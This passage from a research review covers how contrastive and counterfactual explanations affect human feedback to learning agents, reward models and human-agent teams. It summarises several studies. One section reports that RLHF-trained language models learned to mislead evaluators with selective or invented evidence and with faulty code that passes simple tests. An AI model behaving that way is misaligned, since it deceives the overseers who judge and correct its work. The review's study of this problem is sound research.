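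Some of the human shoppers in their WebShop data made poor choices, so Zhang and colleagues wrote reflections only for demonstrations of tasks that could be finished in fewer than 15 steps. This removes some poor examples, but a short session can still end with the wrong product.

Checking outcomes would be a better safeguard, but Early Experience checks them only one step ahead. In the rescue, the immediate result of clearing the rubble is a slightly smaller pile, which looks like progress, while going round leads to an empty corridor. To find out which route is better, the agent would have to follow both to the end. ReflectPO does use final results and doesn't need an expert, but a good action can still look bad if the agent makes an unrelated mistake later.

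Reinforcement learning after imitation or self-reflection can correct some of the expert's errors, because the reward depends on completing the task rather than on matching the expert. On WebShop, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 58% to 90% after self-reflection and from 47% to 81% after imitation. But reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to score the result, and Zhang and colleagues designed Early Experience largely for tasks that lack one.

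## Do an agent's explanations help people give it better feedback?

After the rescue, the partner could ask the robot why it cleared the rubble rather than going round. If the robot had estimated that the detour would take fifteen minutes, the partner can correct the estimate. If it had expected the corridor's ceiling to collapse, the partner can tell it the ceiling is sound. Without an explanation, the partner would have to guess which mistake to correct.

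When an agent explains a choice, a person can use the explanation to find an error, and the agent can then train on the person's correction. In their survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Retzlaff, Das and colleagues list counterfactuals among the explanations that suit this stage of training, but warn that people may need many of them to understand a complex agent. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), people correct the agent more directly, by editing its explanation to repair its behaviour.

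An explanation could improve three things:

- the person's understanding of the agent;
- the accuracy of the person's feedback;
- the agent's behaviour after it trains on that feedback.

An explanation can improve a person's understanding of an agent without improving their feedback, or improve their feedback without improving the agent. For example, someone working with a robot may understand that it overestimates detours but have only a −1 button to express this. Even an accurate correction at one door can make the robot perform worse at others.

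### Showing where another action would have led

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested how explanations affect people's understanding of an agent. Its method, COViz, shows the results of the agent's chosen action and of an alternative in the same video. At each moment in a simulation, the program makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for a few steps, and then returns to the original moment. The viewer sees the alternative as a red car that starts in the same place as the agent's green one and drives away from it.

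A person can't watch every such pair, so the program picks the moments where the choice mattered most. It compares the agent's own estimates of how good its situation is at the end of each path:

importance = |value at the end of the chosen path − value at the end of the alternative path|

The researchers trained three agents to drive on a motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent gave more weight to. Some saw COViz, others saw bars showing how much of each reward the agent expected from an action, and a third group saw the two combined.

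| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination of COViz and the bars was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped them, but in the first study each person saw only one kind of explanation. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz alone and the bars alone as better than random guessing, which can only be true if the questions had more than two possible answers, because guessing between two would score 50%.

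People didn't necessarily like what helped them. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last.

Nobody in these studies gave the agents feedback, so the studies show only that people understood the agents better. The alternative COViz shows could also limit how useful it is for correcting mistakes. If the robot's second choice was to wait, the video would compare clearing the rubble with waiting, and the partner would learn nothing about why the robot rejected the detour. The researchers suggest letting users choose the alternative.

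### Asking which differences should matter

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, by Andi Peng and colleagues, goes on to collect feedback. In the paper's example, a robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the mug, the table or something else caused it. The method has four steps:

1. The owner demonstrates what the robot should have done.
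2. A program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot's current policy do the same. Here, the change is a ceramic mug instead of a glass one.
3. The owner sees the failure and the imagined success, and says whether the difference should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the demonstration with other materials and trains the policy on them.

The third step is necessary because the right answer depends on the owner. An owner who considers the glass object a cup rather than a mug wouldn't want the robot to fetch it.

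Twenty people answered questions about 12 tasks in three simulated environments. They identified the cause of the agent's failure significantly more often with the counterfactual than from the failure alone (p < 0.001 in each environment). The improvement was largest with a robot arm that could encounter 29 shapes and 81 colours. Some improvement is built into the method, because the counterfactual changes the feature that caused the failure. But participants also had to judge whether that feature should matter, and they recognised that it should in 79% of the cases where the task made it relevant.

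The researchers then retrained the policies, and more accurate feedback led to more efficient learning. This feedback came from a program, which chose the correct feature as often as participants had in that environment and a random one the rest of the time. A program also supplied the demonstrations. The experiment therefore connects explanations to more accurate feedback, and more accurate feedback to more efficient learning, but the researchers didn't train any policy on an individual participant's answers.

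### Checking whether feedback helped

People also need to know whether their corrections worked. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and replaced actions they disagreed with. The program then offered an updated agent in one of four ways:

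- it only announced the update, which participants couldn't reject;
- it showed the old and new agents on the board where the person had given feedback;
- it showed both on a random board;
- it showed both on the board where their scores differed most.

In the group that only received announcements, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. The rest left the score unchanged or lowered it, even though the corrections were sincere.

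Seeing the most different board helped people catch harmful updates. They chose correctly between the old and new agents in 72.7% of these cases, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. The original board was better for recognising local improvements (89.8% against 77.7%) and gave people a clearer sense of how their feedback had changed the agent. A replay of the same blocked door could show that the rescue robot now goes round it, but not that the robot also goes round when a single plank blocks the way.

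People who saw the most different board ended up with better agents, averaging 9.77, compared with 9.02 for people who saw random boards and 8.11 for people who only got announcements. The comparison with announcements exaggerates the value of the explanation, because that group had no chance to reject bad updates.

Solomon and colleagues' program chose from six ready-made policies rather than retraining the agent. Among the policies similar to the current one, it picked the one that agreed most with the person's corrections. The program also needed the true scoring formula to find the most different board. With that formula, it could have rejected the harmful updates without asking anyone. Designers who rely on human feedback because they can't write such a formula would need another method, such as finding boards where the two policies choose different actions.

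### Telling people what the agent doesn't know

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, come closest to testing the whole loop with people. Their robot learns a reward from demonstrations and names what it is unsure about. Suppose three people show it how to carry coffee across a table. They tilt the cup by 1, 2 and 1 degrees, and pass a laptop at distances of 10, 25 and 40 cm. The robot can infer that the cup should stay upright, but it can't tell whether the distance to the laptop is unimportant or the demonstrators weren't paying attention to it.

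To find features that vary this widely, the program compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies in simulations where an agent does or doesn't try to control it. The robot then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. This explanation has no foil, but it too shows the person what needs correcting.

Twelve people tried three versions with a real robot arm. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In another, it first showed people what it had learned to do. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, relearned the reward, and measured the quality of the movements selected using that reward.

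| What the robot did before asking | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The explanation was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), although the differences were small. Seeing the robot's behaviour was no better than seeing nothing, even though the researchers had told everyone the robot's goal. People apparently struggled to tell from a movement alone which part of their teaching had failed.

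Part of the gain may have come from how the program used the new demonstrations. When the robot named a feature, the program relied on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and on the old ones for the rest. It couldn't do this when the robot didn't name a feature. The explanations in the experiment were also always correct. A robot that named the wrong feature could waste people's effort or distract them from the real problem.

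Even so, Merker and colleagues relearned the reward from what each participant actually did after an explanation. Neither of the other two studies that collected feedback did this.

### What a reward model responds to

People's preferences often reach a language model through a reward model, which scores its answers in training. If the reward model has learned to reward the wrong things, the language model will learn them too. But a score of 2.3 doesn't show which features of an answer led to it.

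In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start with two answers to the same question, one of which a reward model prefers. They ask a language model to make the preferred answer worse, or the rejected one better, in one of 15 respects, such as correctness, harmlessness or length. They then check whether the reward model changes its preference.

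Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other answer 1. If a ruder version of the preferred answer scores 1.5, the preference stays the same, but if a factually wrong version scores 0.5, the preference flips, so correctness mattered more than politeness in this comparison. The share of preferences that flip after edits to one quality, such as politeness, shows how sensitive the reward model is to that quality.

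The edits can also reveal faults that don't show in the original scores. When someone asked for help betting on dog fights, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above the other answer. But making the refusal disrespectful to the user raised its score. Adding details about how to identify a winning dog also raised the other answer's score, in one case above that of the refusal. Jiang and colleagues suggest using such examples to retrain reward models, but didn't do so.

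Their method can only find preferences that fit its 15 categories, and it needs new edits for every pair of answers. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to write its own explanations of a reward model's preferences. It starts by imitating explanations from GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each pair of answers, and a program tests them in both directions:

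- it adds the described quality to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise;
- it removes that quality from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall.

For example, the explainer proposed that a reward model gave higher scores to answers that responded directly before giving background. This explanation passed two tests on answers to the question "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct denial to the end of the better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

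The program then uses DPO to make the explainer more likely to write explanations that pass both tests and less likely to write those that don't. This is the "counterfactual preference feedback" in the paper's title. The feedback comes from how the reward model's scores change after the edits rather than from people's opinions, so training doesn't favor a plausible explanation if the scores don't change as predicted.

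Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's and 19–23% of those based on Jiang and colleagues' categories. Most explanations therefore failed at least one test, and someone who relied on them without checking would often be misled.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to improve the reward models. They found six suspicious preferences in the models, including ones for padding, polished language and more assertive wording. They had a language model add these features to rejected answers without improving their substance, then trained the reward models to keep rejecting those answers. The table shows scores on a test of resistance to such tricks.

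| Reward model | Before | Extra ordinary training | Training on the edited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The middle column matters because any extra preference data helped. The targeted examples added a further 0.4 to 3.1 points. On a separate test of general judgement, one reward model improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

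In this work, the researchers retrained only the reward models. They didn't use the improved models to train a language model or test whether the explanations helped people give better preferences.

### When an explanation persuades people of a mistake

Assertive wording can influence people as well as reward models. If a robot gives a convincing reason for clearing the rubble, its partner may approve a choice that deserved a −1, and that approval then trains the robot to repeat the mistake.

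In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in a related task. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three-quarters also saw its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

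People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a robot makes 60 good choices and 40 bad ones. Without explanations, its trainer approves 48 of the good choices and 12 of the bad ones, and so judges 76 of the 100 correctly. With explanations, the trainer approves 54 good choices and 18 bad ones, and again judges 76 correctly. But the trainer now misses six more mistakes, and so doesn't suggest better actions for them. Studies of feedback should therefore report separately how often people approve bad actions and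 reject good ones.

Training on approval can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with rewards based on human judgements or designed to imitate them. The tasks were to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

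Training made people 6 to 14 percentage points more likely to approve the models' work, but barely made the work more correct. People's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another, and their approval rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

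Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that explanations can become more misleading when an agent is rewarded for approval. Nobody asked the models to deceive anyone, but rewarding arguments that people accept was enough to produce arguments that are hard to reject. The experiment doesn't show that explanations make feedback worse than no explanations, because it didn't include a group that judged answers without arguments.

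Some explanations seem to avoid this risk. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI that quoted relevant evidence and explained how it supported the verdict. They relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. The researchers think the quotations may have made flawed reasoning easier to notice, but warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

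This is a reason for the rescue robot to give explanations its partner can check. "I expected the detour to take fifteen minutes" gives the partner an estimate to compare with the real route, while "clearing was the more reliable strategy" doesn't. The partner could also suggest a correction before hearing the robot's reason and revise it afterwards. Researchers could then see how often the explanation led the partner to fix a bad correction or abandon a good one.

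## Do these signals improve learning in human-agent teams?

Most of the trainers described so far took no part in the task. Karalus and Lindner's trainer was a program, and the people who taught Yang and colleagues' robot arm to fetch a spoon only taught. The rescue robot's partner is part of a human-agent team, in which at least one person and one agent work towards a shared goal and each affects the result. The partner may be treating a victim when the robot starts on the wrong pile of rubble, and both partner and robot may work differently after the rescue.

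### Who learns?

When a human-robot team gets faster after its members start explaining things to each other, the robot may be choosing better routes, or its human partner may better understand what it can do. The two may also have found a routine that suits only them, such as the human checking the corridors while the robot waits at the door.

Researchers could tell these apart by pairing each trained member with a new partner. Suppose a new robot and a new partner take 12 minutes to reach a victim, and the same pair takes 6 minutes after training. The trained robot takes 9 minutes with a new partner, and the trained partner takes 10 with a new robot. The robot's learning accounts for three of the six minutes saved, the partner's for two, and the last minute depends on the two working together. This split assumes that the gains add up, which they may not, because a partner who has learned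 to send the robot round is less useful once the robot goes round by itself.

Researchers often use "co-learning" to mean that humans and agents both learn from working together. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) reserve it for deliberate learning that lasts, and use "co-adaptation" for quicker adjustments that may not last. Others use the two words interchangeably, as Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a review of 77 papers. Several of the reviewed studies had ten participants or fewer.

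### A fair test

Researchers could test whether contrastive explanations help a robot learn from its teammate by having many pairs work through the same simulated rescues. Whenever the robot made a mistake, its partner would name a better action. One group of partners would add nothing, another would add a full explanation, and a third would add a contrastive one. The researchers would then stop the explanations and measure the robot's choices and the team's speed in new rescues.

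| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| One group names the better action without a reason | The correction alone produced the gain |
| One group gives full explanations | Any reason would have helped as much |
| Every robot gets the same number of corrections | One group's robots had more examples |
| Every partner spends the same time on feedback | One group's partners put in more effort |
| The explanations stop before the final test | The robot was following instructions, not learning |
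| The final test uses new buildings | The robot memorised the right route |

Controlling both time and the number of corrections is awkward. If a full explanation takes 12 seconds and a contrastive one takes 5, ten full explanations take 120 seconds and ten contrastive ones take 50. The researchers could make the contrastive group wait for the other 70 seconds, but saving time may be the main advantage of a contrastive explanation during a rescue. They should therefore also run a version that fixes only the time, so that partners could give 24 contrastive explanations in the time that ten full ones take.

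The same design works when the robot explains its choices to its partner, except that the final test then measures the partner's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues did something similar with people choosing exercises, but those people weren't working in a team.

### What people learn from an agent's explanations

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand agents better when the agents give reasons for refusing to take over a job, such as lacking the skill, being too far away or being too busy. Each participant worked with two software agents on two simulated tasks, repairing a damaged ship and rescuing victims from buildings, some of which had collapsed. Team members could ask each other to take over jobs. Each participant did one task with agents that explained their requests and replies, and the other with agents that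 didn't.

The analysis covered 36 people. After working with explaining agents, they were better at predicting when an agent would make, accept or refuse a request. They scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.59 after working with silent agents (p = 0.030), where 1 means every answer was right. They also gave more valid reasons for such requests. But they were no better at naming the best agent for a job or the best job for an agent.

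Schadd and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't improve team performance. However, for the human teams, they report only participants' own ratings, such as how smoothly the collaboration went, and no completion times or scores. Their results for mental effort also conflict, since they describe the difference as not significant but list a p-value of 0.012.

In a pilot without people, agents that swapped jobs based on accurate knowledge of each other's skills searched a ship 43–46% faster than agents that never swapped. Knowing who is good at what can therefore make a team much faster, but the explanations in the main experiment didn't improve people's knowledge of this.

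*The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, comes closer to testing contrast. (This is not the Wu who wrote *Aligning to Illusions*.) In the study, 40 students supervised a simulated robot as it rescued people from burning offices. The robot made routine decisions itself and left morally sensitive ones to the student, such as whether to send a firefighter in to rescue someone. Half the students saw a chart of how much each feature of the situation contributed to the robot's estimate of moral sensitivity. The other half saw the same chart plus changes to the situation that would have led to the opposite decision.

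Wu calls the addition a contrastive explanation, but by this report's definitions it is a counterfactual one. Students who saw it trusted the robot's abilities more, rating them 5.82 out of 7 compared with 5.38 (p = 0.029). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the reported figures look like they come from a one-tailed test for paired measurements, even though the two groups contained different people. Moral trust didn't differ significantly. Students who saw the addition were less satisfied with the explanations, rating their satisfaction 3.59 out of 5 compared with 3.89, but Wu tested only whether satisfaction was higher.

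The students with the extra explanation overrode the robot in 1.6% of cases, compared with 6% for those without it, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.092). Fewer overrides are an improvement only if the robot was right, and Wu didn't measure whether it was, what students learned, or how well the team did.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, measured team scores in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups in a cramped kitchen. Each of 38 people played four 80-second games with the same kind of agent, which was silent, displayed short messages or spoke them aloud. In a typical message, the agent announced that it would now fetch an onion, without giving a reason or mentioning an alternative. The experiment therefore tested neither full nor contrastive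 explanations.

| Agent | People | Average score | Improvement per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 14 | 125 | 4.6 |
| Text messages | 14 | 113 | 8.0 |
| Spoken messages | 10 | 116 | 11.2 |

None of these differences were significant. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.087 for silence against both kinds of message). In a shorter version of the paper, Fernandes and Sardinha report that the silent group improved by 5.4 points, with a p-value of 0.158. The groups with messages may also have improved faster because they started lower. By a rough calculation from the averages, they went from about 100 points to 128, while the silent group went from about 118 to 132.

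Explanations may still help a team, because the experiment had too few people to reliably detect an effect smaller than 0.86 standard deviations on the score. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may have needed little help. Fernandes and Sardinha point to an earlier Minecraft experiment in which status messages helped beginners, while explanations made experts perform worse.

In one of the researchers' clearer results, people rated their bond with the speaking agent lowest, at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the agent that displayed text and 4.7 for the silent one. They think this happened because the speaking agent rechose its next job at every moment, so it often announced one thing and did another. An accurate explanation can become misleading a second later, and a teammate who has already acted on it is then worse off.

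### When people try to teach a teammate

In another TNO experiment, people corrected a robot after it explained its mistake. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (2022), Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues analysed data from 31 people who each did two simulated rescues with a robot. Partway through each rescue, a second earthquake struck, and the team had to check the nearby buildings again. In the first rescue, the robot ignored the second earthquake.

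Before the second rescue, 16 participants read a report of the robot's beliefs and goals at the time of its mistake. They then completed a rule for what the robot should do after an earthquake, and a program showed how the rule would change its behaviour. The other 15 went straight to the second rescue.

Afterwards, all 16 people in the teaching group could explain what the robot had done after the earthquake, compared with six of the 15 people in the other group. But the teaching group's teams did not perform better. Both groups improved, and the group that did no teaching caught up after rescuing fewer victims, or rescuing them in worse condition, the first time.

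This doesn't show whether the teaching worked, because the robot couldn't learn. A researcher hidden in another room controlled it with a script, and in the second rescue it responded correctly to the earthquake in both groups. Thirteen people had written a correct rule and three had written a wrong one, but the robot behaved the same way for all of them.

The experiment does show why researchers shouldn't rely on trainers' impressions. Nine of the 16 people who had tried to teach the robot described it as better in the second rescue, compared with two of the other 15. The robot had improved equally for everyone, and nobody's teaching had caused the improvement.

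In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Chang and colleagues let people make changes that affected their teammate. Fifty people played four rounds of Overcooked-AI in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass each other ingredients. In the other, they could work separately or share ingredients to make more valuable soups. For four of the five groups, the agent's policy was a small decision tree.

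| Group (ten people each) | Between rounds | Significant improvement in the open kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The person changed the agent's tree | yes |
| Retraining | The agent trained on the person's play, and the person saw its new tree | yes |
| Viewing | The person saw the tree, which never changed | no |
| Hidden tree | The person saw nothing | no |
| Neural network | The person saw nothing | no |

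People who only saw the tree did no better than people who played with the same agent without seeing it. In the open kitchen, people who could edit the tree reached higher best scores than either of those groups (p < 0.05). So being able to act on what they understood about the agent apparently helped. But no group improved significantly in the kitchen with the barrier, and a significant gain in one group of ten people but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

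Paleja and colleagues also didn't limit the editing time, so the editing group could spend longer thinking about the game between rounds, an advantage that the fair test would remove. People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the open kitchen, which suggests that the method suits some partners much better than others. Editing a tree is also closer to programming than to giving feedback, since the agent doesn't have to work out what a remark means for its policy.

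Starting with a better agent helped teams at least as much as editing did. In the kitchen with the barrier, teams with the neural network reached significantly higher best scores than every other group. In the open kitchen, they did not differ significantly from the editing group. No team there came close to the 408 points that two simple scripted players scored by sharing ingredients.

### When the agent learns from its partner

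In Paleja and colleagues' retraining group, the agent learned from a real teammate's actions rather than from anything the teammate said. After each round, a program used imitation learning to adjust a model of the person's play, and the agent practised with this model for five minutes. If practice made the agent worse, the researchers kept its previous policy.

van Zoelen and colleagues also studied an agent that really learned, this time during the task itself. Twenty-four people each did eight runs with a robot, clearing rocks from an earthquake victim. In each phase of a run, the robot chose one of three strategies: picking up every rock it could, waiting and moving large rocks, or breaking rocks. It lost points for time and for injuries to the victim. Since every result was negative and untried strategies started at zero, the robot tried each strategy once before repeating any, which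 took up most of its first three runs.

Seven people learned to guide their robots by waiting on top of a rock until the robot moved or broke it. These robots learned to move large rocks and break rocks earlier than the robots of people who didn't adapt. The researchers suggest that the people's learning helped their robots learn, but they didn't test this statistically. The robots may also have influenced the people, who could have started guiding a robot because it already favoured those strategies. The robots learned only from results, not from human feedback, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improve such feedback.

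Preference comparisons could supply such feedback, but in a team, the partner may prefer one clip of a rescue to another because of something the partner did. A robot that can't predict its partner's actions will struggle to turn that preference into a policy of its own.

In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested how well agents learn from preferences when their partner's policy varies or its actions are unavailable. Programs supplied both the preferences and the partner's actions. The tasks included motorway driving and controlling a simulated robot whose joints the agent and its partner shared. Three existing algorithms learned best when the partner always followed the same policy and supplied its actions throughout training. They did worse when the partner switched between three policies from one episode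 to the next, especially if the task required cooperation. They did much worse when the agent had to substitute random actions for its partner's.

A real partner couldn't supply that much information. In one test, Bhambri and colleagues cut off the partner's actions after a tenth of the training, and performance dropped immediately. That tenth was still 100,000 steps, which would take a person acting once a second almost 28 hours.

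None of these experiments compares contrastive feedback with full feedback when a person gives it to a learning teammate. In the closest ones, a person edits a tree or writes a rule, but the researchers did not vary the kind of reason the person gave.

A partner could also give feedback in words. Kouridakis, Patiniotis Spyropoulos and Vouros (2026) propose a design for this in *Human-Centric Reflective Architecture for Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*. They treat a joint decision as a stochastic game, in which what happens next depends on both players' actions and on chance. Their architecture combines models calibrated to people with reinforcement learning agents that use linguistic feedback in repeated rounds of reflection. In the rescue, such an agent might suggest clearing the rubble, hear that the detour is quicker, reflect and suggest something else.

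Kouridakis and colleagues report that the architecture makes decisions more effective and gives high-quality recommendations. This gain could come from the feedback, the models of people or the reflection. To find out what a contrast adds, researchers would have to change only the wording of the feedback. They would also need people to write it, because feedback from a model of a person can show that an agent can use such remarks, but not that a busy teammate would make them.

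### Why gains may shrink inside a team

A trainer who only watches an agent can catch most of its mistakes, but a teammate is also busy with other things and may miss more of them. In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment, several people didn't notice the text messages until the later games. One had been watching the middle of the screen, and the messages were at the bottom. Similarly, a partner who is bandaging a victim may not see the robot choose the wrong route. A TAMER agent learns nothing when it gets no feedback, but an agent that treated silence as approval would learn to repeat the mistake.

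The partner may also notice the mistake but comment on it late. TAMER allows for a short delay in a trainer's response, but a partner with both hands full might take 20 seconds. By then the robot is doing something else, and a −1 would count against the wrong action. "You should have gone round rather than clearing the rubble" still makes sense that late, because it names both the fact and the foil. In teams, contrastive feedback might therefore have an advantage that experiments with attentive trainers can't reveal.

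Explaining takes time from the task. Ten seconds of explanation is an eighth of an 80-second cooking game, so a team could easily lose more by explaining than it gains before the game ends. In a rescue, the same ten seconds might save eight minutes at the next blocked door. An experiment that measures only the rounds with explanations would include the lost time but miss most of the benefit. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues and Paleja and colleagues avoided this problem by having people teach between rounds, when there was no hurry, but a partner who waits until after a rescue may have forgotten what the robot did.

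Adapting to an agent takes effort too. Bhambri and colleagues had 20 people prepare a dish in a version of Overcooked with an agent that could pass them a bowl. When people had to choose their own actions around the agent, they took 93 seconds on average, compared with 46 when they followed a fixed plan, and they found the task more demanding. Only two of the six people who used the agent's bowl finished the dish, while all ten who fetched their own did. The fixed plan also told people what to do, so without it they probably spent some of the extra time working out the task rather than the agent. Still, people who are busy anticipating the agent have less attention left for correcting it.

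A partner who adapts well can also hide the robot's mistakes. Suppose the partner learns that the robot always clears rubble, and starts running ahead to call it into the side corridor. The robot no longer makes the mistake with that partner, so nobody corrects it. The team's score improves even though the robot has learned nothing. Only a test with swapped partners would reveal this, because the robot would go back to clearing rubble.

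If the robot does learn, it may adapt to habits that its partner is about to drop. Agents can be very sensitive to such changes. When Paleja and colleagues put ingredients on a counter for an agent that had trained with a model of human players, the agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game, apparently because the strategy was unfamiliar to it.

Knowing the reason for a correction could help the robot detect when the correction no longer applies. Suppose the partner starts bringing a crowbar, and the two of them can now clear the rubble in one minute. A robot that learned only "go round" will keep taking the detour, but one that also learned that the choice depended on time can start clearing again.
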